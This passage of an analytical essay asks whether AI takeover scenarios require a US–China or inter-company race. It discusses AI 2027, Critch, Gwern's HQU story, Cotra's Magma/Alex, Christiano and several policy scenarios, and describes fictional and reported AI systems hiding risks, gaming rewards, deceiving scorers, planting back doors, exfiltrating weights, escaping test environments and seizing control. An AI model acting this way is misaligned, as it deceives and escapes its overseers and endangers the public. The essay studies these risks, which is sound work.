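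In 2025 Triolo thought officials in Beijing knew about the American belief in a decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion may be a sign that they had begun to do so. But by then Americans had been talking about an AI race for nine years, and there was still no public sign that China's government had made superintelligence a national goal.

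If Beijing did come to believe the story, it might not choose to race. Werner suggests that a China convinced it could never catch up might try to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. It might also attack, because no treaty would guarantee its independence once the winner deployed its AI, and the story would then have helped to cause a war rather than a race. Losing sides often attacked in the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran.

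### Lobbyists and forecasters

Wang's ad and *AI 2027* both describe a race with China, but only the ad urges America to win it. *Against racing to AGI* mentions *AI 2027* in the same passage as company lobbying and the Action Plan, but notes that Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a race without endorsing one.

The lobbyists and the forecasters can still have the same effect, because they share many premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds that even people who want to win the race often think an unaligned superintelligence would be impossible to control, but are optimistic that someone will solve the problem in time. An optimistic reader could therefore accept every event in *AI 2027* up to the committee's vote and conclude that America needs a bigger lead.

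Aschenbrenner drew roughly that conclusion in his essays. Soon after publishing them, he started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He may be sincere, but he would profit from the building boom he recommended.

*AI 2027* probably alarmed Beijing less than its plot would suggest, since most of the Chinese coverage that researchers found left out the rivalry or mentioned it only in passing. Industry lobbying is also on a much larger scale than the scenario. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that has raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the AI industry and opposes policies that it believes would help China gain "global AI superiority".

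### Replies to the charge

China and the United States were rivals over trade, technology and military power before many people in Washington worried about superintelligence. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some competition over AI is inevitable for now. A cautious American government might have kept the best American chips from China even if AGI were impossible.

Triolo nevertheless traces the chip controls partly to the race story. The idea of restricting computing power began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 its supporters increasingly focused on China, which they feared might reach AGI first. If this history is right, the race story did affect Beijing, but mainly through the policies it helped produce.

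Saying nothing about a real race would also be dangerous, because a government unaware of it could neither prepare for it nor try to end it. Silence wouldn't reassure Beijing much, since Chinese officials can see how much American companies are spending on data centers. Werner accepts that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and Washington were lagging behind, but in August 2024, with China apparently about a year behind, Werner thought the situation was very different. These points justify an accurate warning, but not telling officials without good evidence that a race has begun.

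A warning can also prevent what it predicts, because leaders who believe that a race would end in a takeover have a reason to negotiate. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, but in September he proposed the AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. His competitive talk evidently didn't rule out cooperation, although there is no evidence that a takeover scenario prompted his proposal.

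Some supporters of racing could accept the whole charge and still want to race. They could argue that if only America is racing now, it should be able to win even if China joins later. In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks what such people plan to do after winning. If China were a year or two behind, it would soon have AGI too, and by then America would have given it a strong reason to compete.

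### How to tell a self-fulfilling story from an accurate forecast

If China started a central superintelligence project in 2027, people who think the race story is an accurate forecast and people who think it is self-fulfilling would both say the project proved them right. The project alone wouldn't show which group was right, because a race would be expected on either view.

The best evidence would be records of why Beijing made the decision. Party documents that cited American speeches or chip controls as the reason would support the charge, while plans that predated the American policies, or that relied on results from China's own laboratories, would support the forecast. But such records could stay secret for decades.

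Changes in American policy provide another test. If China wanted its own chips only because of American controls, it should lose interest when the controls are relaxed. But when Washington loosened its limits on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Perhaps China had always wanted to be self-sufficient, or perhaps it decided because of the controls never to depend on American suppliers again. If China suddenly put most of its scarce chips into one AGI project soon after an American announcement, that would be much harder to explain as ordinary industrial policy.

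AI Impacts distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation in which going fast really is each side's best move. Only the second would justify giving up on coordination, because only then could each side assume the other would never stop. One way to find out which is the case would be to offer a joint halt that both sides could verify. A government determined to get superintelligence first would probably refuse, while one racing only out of fear would have good reason to accept. Acceptance would be weaker evidence than refusal, since a country that is behind may want a halt because it expects to lose.

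There was no public record of such an offer by early December 2026.

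## Competition between companies as the cause

American AI companies compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers, and in some takeover scenarios this competition is the main cause of the catastrophe. The people who ignore the warnings in these scenarios are afraid of losing to another American company, so a treaty with China would not ease their fear.

### OpenBrain's American rivals

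*AI 2027* has two races from the start. In late 2025, OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and the other against its American competitors. It plans to win both by building AI that speeds up AI research. China's leader does not commit to the race until mid-2026.

OpenBrain's main public releases respond to competitors. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several other companies' models have matched or beaten its previous model. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini. Outside testers have had the model for only a week, and their first results suggest that it is extremely dangerous.

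Competition between US companies therefore helps explain why OpenBrain has an AI like Agent-4 so early, while fear of China is the main argument for continuing to use it in October.

### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain much stronger competition from other US companies. At the start of 2027, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only a month behind it in AI research, measured on internal models, while DeepCent is more than six months behind.

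In the spring OpenBrain lets its model reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry far more information than text but that people can't read. NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris tries it, finds it makes cheating harder to catch, and goes back to readable text to protect its reputation for reliability. By August Elaris has fallen so far behind using the slower method that it switches too, with the help of NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal activity.

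In May and June the companies' executives argue about releasing their new agents. Some want more time to fix faults, and would rather use the compute for research than for customers. Others reply that the first company to market gets the revenue and investment, which the companies need to keep building data centers. The companies release the agents, and profits and unemployment both rise sharply.

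One hospital network uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely needed. Weeks later, the software dispenses extra doses while the system is busy, and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers. Its training had rewarded speed and had never included the conditions that caused the deaths.

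NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2 and retrains its next model, Neuro-3, but cannot tell whether Neuro-3 is honest or only better at hiding its faults. It uses the model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. NeuroMorph and Elaris first discuss a merger because they want to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain, not because of DeepCent.

In October the White House shuts down Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers take a copy. DeepCent decides to freeze that copy too. Before DeepCent does so, the copy sends its weights to cryptocurrency mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On November 5 it publishes them on every platform it can reach, so that any government with enough compute can run it. Then it writes to the leaders of dozens of countries and offers to help them stand up to the United States.

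### What a crowded race changes

According to the scenario, a close race between companies has three effects. Each company is more afraid to slow down, so it uses more of its compute for capability and less for safety. The companies also rush to market to raise money, so powerful AI reaches the public sooner. Finally, there are more kinds of advanced AI, which makes it more likely both that one company gets alignment right and that another gets it badly wrong.

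The author thinks only the fear of slowing down clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. Early release probably makes one less likely, because people who have seen what AI can do demand more scrutiny. After the hospital deaths, Congress requires the companies to hand over the weights of their best models for security tests and spends $1.5 billion on safety research. The deaths and the lost jobs also prepare the public to take the leaked memo about Agent-4 seriously.

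Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence that an incident can change companies' behavior without mass deaths. A commenter on the scenario doubts that four deaths would change anything, and guesses that it would take about 10,000. In July, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Nobody died, but OpenAI paused its model training. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for a way to slow AI development.

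The same incident complicates the case for early release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models involved in the Hugging Face hack were unreleased. OpenAI alerted people by choosing to disclose the hack, which a company as secretive as OpenBrain might not have done.

The scenario is weak evidence that competition between companies would cause a takeover. Rivalry leads NeuroMorph to release a dangerous product, but it also gives the President a substitute for Agent-4. China also matters a great deal, since Agent-4 gets out through a Chinese theft.

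### Critch's production web

In the stories that the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), catastrophe doesn't require rivalry between states. He begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers can hand over nearly all of their jobs to it, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

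The most automated companies trade with one another because they make deals fastest. Some of them use robots to build almost anything, and others supply the materials, land and electricity. Before long they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, partly because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no ordinary paper trail. The companies are also hard to sue, because American-style antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, everyone depends on them and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen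 run out.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. The order doesn't matter because every company is under pressure to produce more cheaply. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member.

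The race argument depends on a decision-maker who overrides a warning. In the production web, nobody makes a decision as large as the one about Agent-4. Each company's board automates a little more because its competitors have, and a company that refused would only lose business to them. No army or foreign government is involved, so the same outcome could occur in a world with a single country.

One could call this ordinary misalignment, because an AI that truly served its company's shareholders would work as hard to secure their drinking water as to secure electricity for its factories. But competition can itself weaken alignment. A board might begin with an AI executive that consults it regularly, find that the meetings slow the company down, and tell the AI to stop asking. The board would still prefer every company to keep the meetings, but it would fall behind if it were the only one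 that did.

The stories have no dates or probabilities, and Critch offers them as illustrations. Governments have years to act in them, compared with a few months in *AI 2027*. The best support for the stories is that companies already describe this kind of pressure in their own safety policies.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the company widened an exception to its restrictions based on what rivals were doing. At first, Anthropic could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended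 the exception to cases where any competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now promises stronger safeguards in some areas only if other companies adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

The introduction to Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It makes this argument without mentioning China.

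The race argument can also apply between American companies, even if coming second to one does no harm in itself. In the earlier example of expected losses, a pause cuts the leader's risk of a takeover from 30% to 5%. Suppose the rival is a more reckless American company whose AI has a 50% risk, and that a safe victory by that company would cause no loss. Continuing still has an expected loss of 30. Pausing has a larger one if it gives the rival more than about a 56% chance of winning, which is easy to believe when the rival is only a month behind. The rival can make the same calculation, so if each company thinks the other is the reckless one, neither stops.

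Competition between American companies can also shorten their lead over China. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's policy now treats RAND's SL4, the level of protection against leading intelligence agencies, only as an industry-wide recommendation. A company that delays such protection to keep up with its American rivals leaves its model easier for China to steal.

So far the change is better evidence about what companies promise than about what they do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and in July it wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. It also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguards that were more effective at a similar cost. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They worry more that other companies will weaken their promises without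 adding anything like Anthropic's new public risk reports.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes similar pressure. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Yet OpenAI is directing its research toward AI that improves itself, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, whoever built it. He also promises that OpenAI will hold back unilaterally when necessary.

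Some employees doubt such promises. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, Mills reported in November that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release, and that some feared executives would put profits first.

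These sources are anonymous, and their fears don't show what executives will do. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Some employees want to keep the best models inside the companies. This would ease the pressure to release them too early, but it would also make the public less likely to notice what the models can do. It would not have helped with Agent-4, which OpenBrain never released.

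### A law for one race and a treaty for the other

A government can in principle end a race between its own companies by passing a law. If the law stops every company at once, none has to fear that a domestic rival will keep going, and officials can inspect data centers in their own country without a foreign government's permission. In the three-company scenario, the President shuts down Agent-4 within three weeks of the leak, but reaching the treaty with China takes a drone attack, nuclear threats and an AI negotiator.

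American law would also apply to the leading companies. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, as the most pivotal in the industry. Pachocki wants governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce safety standards that a developer must meet before it can continue. Anthropic likewise thinks outside bodies should judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

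The companies' record on legislation is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really faces a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

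Existing state laws would not stop a race. California's SB 53 requires developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks but does not specify when they must stop. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

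A national law also applies only within that country. In another version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The countries are competing for business rather than preparing for war, but they still need an agreement with one another to keep strict rules.

### Whether China is an excuse

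Some critics suspect that companies talk about China to excuse a race they are really running against each other. The companies' own explanations give this some support. Anthropic and Pachocki both attribute the pressure to continue mainly to other developers and to staying at the frontier. Companies mention China far more when they ask the US government for policies, as OpenAI did in its suggestions for the 2025 AI Action Plan.

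Although competition with China is a convenient excuse, Chinese companies are only months behind on released models, and they could keep going if every American company stopped. The July petition, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes "each company—and country" as being under intense competitive pressure. Dario Amodei and Pachocki signed it, according to Fortune.

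Competition from American companies and from China both limit how long the leading company can pause, but the closest rival matters most. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of China, and all three would do research at the same speed. The leader can pause alone for one month before a competitor catches up. If a law stops all the American companies, the pause can last six months. A treaty that stopped only China would still leave the leader with one month. To pause for longer than six months, the country would need both the law and the treaty.

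A month's investigation, like the one into Agent-4, would use up the company's whole lead over its American competitor but only a sixth of its lead over China. A domestic law binding both companies might therefore be enough for a short pause. The critics are right that China is a poor excuse for refusing one, at least while China is that far behind.

But fear of China can prevent the law from passing. In *AI 2027* the trailing American companies fail to get one passed, and by August the White House believes it must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave much the same reason in September 2026, when AI companies were asking governments to help slow them all down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios.

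## Takeover stories that need no race

Bessent objects to a pause on the grounds that somebody else would carry on developing AI. Several well-known takeover stories don't depend on such a rival. A story belongs in this group if the AI would still take over with the rival country or company removed and nothing else changed.

The race ending of *AI 2027* probably fails this removal test. OpenBrain might still have trained a misaligned Agent-4, but without DeepCent close behind, the committee would have had little reason to refuse a month's investigation. Critch's production web also fails, because its companies automate to keep up with one another. To pass, a story needs another reason why nobody stops the AI. A story that passes can still be very unlikely, since the test only shows whether its explanation depends on a rival.

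### No warning in time

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) takes place in a world that already has an international agreement on dangerous AI. Developers must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days of compute, about a fifth of what Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. The rule is meant to prevent a repeat of an earlier incident involving an AI that used more than 75,000.

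In one story, a reviewer asks a researcher at a large technology company to add error bars to his paper. The researcher keeps the run below the size that would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, because the wait would make him miss the deadline for replying. He starts the job and goes out for drinks.

At three in the morning the system, HQU, suddenly gets much better at a class of tasks. Nobody is watching, and the change would have looked like a small bump on the usual graphs. HQU now understands that it is an AI in training, and works out that seizing the computers that record its reward would earn it more than any task could. Its training includes live internet access, which lets it break into a badly written website and copy itself out without setting off an alarm. Within about a week it has stolen enough cryptocurrency to rent huge amounts of compute, taken over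 a billion devices and trained a far more capable successor.

The only competition behind the run is for a place at an academic conference. The agreement fails because it covers only large training runs, and this one is small. Researchers in the story had expected such an ability to require models at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. A US–China treaty based on counting chips could fail the same way.

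One warning comes, too late, from a very carefully restricted AI at a national laboratory, which works out what is happening and tells the staff to "push the big red button now". The middle managers lack the authority to push it but can check for a false alarm, so they run the analysis again, and HQU destroys the laboratory's computer before they finish. Like OpenBrain's committee, they want better evidence before they act, but fear of a rival plays no part in their delay. International rivalry appears only afterward, when parts of the internet shut down to contain HQU and some governments call this a Western act of war.

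*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a scenario in which an AI hides its plans from the company training it.

The least convincing part of Gwern's story is how much happens in one night. An AI that gained the same abilities over several months would give people many more chances to notice. OpenAI did react when its agents escaped in July 2026, but those agents were only trying to get a better test score. An AI that was hiding long-term aims would have had a reason not to escape.

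### Training that rewards looking safe

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. No competitor appears in the story, and people have plenty of evidence about Alex, nearly all of it reassuring.

Magma trains Alex largely by having people score its work. Scorers are sometimes wrong, so an answer that fits their beliefs sometimes earns more reward than a true one. Cotra imagines an Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would lose reward for saying that the Earth goes around the Sun. A model that understands its own training well will learn to give whatever answer scores best, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

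The obvious fixes still leave Alex with an incentive to deceive. If Magma hires more thoughtful scorers, Alex does best by learning to mislead them. If Magma sets traps to catch bad behavior, Alex does best by working out when it is in one. Even for honesty to do equally well, Magma would have to make sure that deception never helped Alex in any situation it met.

Once Alex has passed its safety tests, Magma puts at least hundreds of thousands of copies to work. Research speeds up so much that the staff can barely follow it, and they can score Alex only on crude results such as profits. By then, the surest way for Alex to get a high score, or almost anything else it might want, is to take control of Magma's computers and keep people away from them. If a copy tries this too early, Magma punishes the attempt, which teaches Alex to wait until it can succeed. OpenBrain makes a similar mistake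 when it retrains Agent-4.

Cotra's story passes the removal test even though it assumes that AI companies are "racing forward". Cotra uses the phrase to mean that Magma keeps building more powerful models and doesn't stop before one of them could defeat humanity. A company could do that slowly and without competitors. Working at half the speed would help only if Magma used the extra time to find a different way of training, which it sees no need to do. Otherwise, the scorers would make the same mistakes.

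In the earlier comparison of expected losses, a developer with no rival does best to pause because its AI has a 30% risk of causing a takeover. Magma would estimate that risk at close to zero, so it would see no point in pausing, even if it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

Magma needs some reason not to settle for a weaker model. Cotra mentions several that involve no rival, such as the hope of eliminating diseases and giving everyone a comfortable standard of living. People who badly want those things will tend to interpret doubtful evidence favorably. Cotra also expects that someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would push ahead, and that everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. A race is therefore one likely reason for Magma to persist, but Alex would learn to deceive its scorers even without a race.

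The assumption that Magma takes only the most basic precautions is harder to accept now than in 2022, because companies have begun to look for this kind of deception. Cotra adopted the assumption to make her argument clear, without claiming it was true. But companies still have no agreed way to tell a safe AI from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. If Alex stopped misbehaving in tests, optimists would say the training had worked, and pessimists would say Alex had only learned to behave well when tested. Another essay on Cold Takes, the blog that published Cotra's, gives strong incentives to race as one reason people might not respond adequately to early problems. The other is the difficulty of measuring whether an AI is safe, which would remain even without a rival.

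### Control given up one useful step at a time

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes people losing control to AI so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. The process begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. AI trained by trial and error becomes extremely good at improving such measurements, and society hands it more and more decisions because the measurements do improve.

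For a while people notice the problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, and that AI pursues measurable goals of its own. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while investors believe they influence the world because their AI advisers tell them so. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for some time.

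Christiano also describes a more violent possibility, in which some AIs seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well in training because good behavior is how an AI gains influence. Later, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could make many automated systems fail together, and nobody could then remove these AIs from power. People could also lose control quietly, with generals one day giving an order that has no effect. Smaller failures would come first, such as an automated company stealing money. But if people dealt with each one efficiently, they might never have the medium-sized disaster that would persuade them to pay for a real solution.

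Competition matters again when a country tries to reverse course. Christiano expects that some governments may "really put on the brakes", but that their countries will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Without rivals, a government could act on the problem without falling behind, but it would first have to recognize the problem while every official measure showed that life was improving. The story passes the removal test, though a world without rivals would have a better chance of recovering.

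Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all that work, the need disappears, even if no AI deceives or attacks anyone. Competition would put any company or country that kept relying on people at a disadvantage. A world government with no competitors could keep relying on people for longer, but it too would need its citizens less each year.

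Stories of gradual takeover are the hardest to test, because their early stages look like ordinary economic growth. They also leave people years to change course. If a takeover happens this way, it will probably be because people did not want to stop, since each step made them better off.

### A single overconfident project

The staff of a project with no serious rival have time to check their work, but they may not want to. Magma is close to having no serious rival, and its staff deploy Alex because they think they have been careful.

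Even without a race, AI developers would have reasons to press ahead. If a project's leaders believed that their AI could cure diseases, they could see each month of delay as lives lost. Scientists also like to finish what they have started. Gwern explains the researcher's decision to begin the run that produces HQU by borrowing a remark that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, made in 1954 about the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that if something is "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about it afterward.

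A lone project would also have no close competitor, so any outside check on it would have to come from people with weaker AI. In the later scenario, by contrast, a competitor's model helps the President judge Agent-4.

OpenBrain is only a partial example, because it cites DeepCent as its reason for refusing to stop in April 2028. Nobody has had a lead of several years in advanced AI, so there is no record of how a company behaves with one. This uncertainty matters most for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead for safety work, which works only if people who have just won the race are still willing to doubt their own AI.

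### Ten endings, one takeover

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios were designed to vary how fast AI improves separately from whether one developer dominates or several compete.

| Scenario | Are the US and China racing? | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | No | AI is useful, cheap and limited | Open models cause a wave of cyberattacks |
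| **Big AI** | No | AI agents raise economic growth | A few American companies put pressure on Europe |
| **Diplomacy** | Not at first | A treaty licenses advanced AI | A pause begins to give way to rivalry |
| **Arms race** | Yes | War over Taiwan | A standoff between three blocs |
| **Take-off** | Yes, through favored companies | Prosperity, with AI running most things | AI takeover |

Four of the ten endings follow an open race between the United States and China, and only one of those four is a takeover. The two Take-off endings share the same history, including the race, until early 2030. In both, a small team at the leading company worries that its AIs seem too perfect, and executives dismiss the concern because the systems work. The endings differ because the AIs turn out to be broadly friendly in one and only pretending to be in the other.

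None of the ten endings has a takeover without a race, but this is weak evidence that a takeover needs one. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. In 64 of these, AI greatly speeds up AI research, nobody has a reliable method of alignment, and the two governments are not in an escalating race. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and kept the ones it thought most useful to policymakers. It assigned no probabilities. Its advisers included Kokotajlo, so the scenarios are not fully independent of *AI 2027*.

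The closest thing to a takeover without a race is an incident in the Diplomacy scenario. An American company's AI agent, Nova, secretly puts back doors into the company's systems while helping to improve their security. A government testing body examines Nova and approves a staged release. Later, a user keeps telling Nova to make money quickly. Nova finds one of its own back doors, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before the authorities shut the copies down. People regain control because Nova is still fairly weak. A much more capable AI that passed the same tests might have been harder to stop.

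### What a race adds

If stories like these are plausible, neither ending the race nor winning it would be enough to make AI safe. Even if China and the United States signed a treaty, a company like Magma could keep training Alex as long as the treaty allowed it. A country far ahead of its rivals would still have to find out whether its own AI was loyal.

The best reply is that a race makes each of these failures more likely. Besides causing the race to the bottom that Rendall and colleagues fear, a race leaves developers less time to notice that anything is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is misaligned and its developer has a 5% chance each month of finding proof. The developer would have about a 10% chance of finding it within two months, the length of OpenBrain's lead, and about a 71% chance within two years. Ending a race could therefore prevent a takeover even if the race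 had no effect on the AI's goals.

The benefit of extra time depends on how the developer uses it. If its tests teach the AI to hide better, as Magma's do, the monthly chance of catching the AI falls, and if the AI hides perfectly, that chance is zero however long the developer looks. Two more years would help much more if researchers spent them on new ways to train an AI or to read its thoughts. In Christiano's story, extra time could simply mean two more years of handing over decisions. The main benefit of ending the race in that story is that a country can slow down without falling behind.

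Rivalry with China can also weaken the response to a failure it did not cause, such as Nova's escape. In 2029 another American company, EthosAI, decides it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those used only inside companies, because it fears people could lose control during training. The two presidents discuss this on a hotline set up after the Nova incident. Neither will risk falling behind, so they restrict public releases but let the internal work continue.
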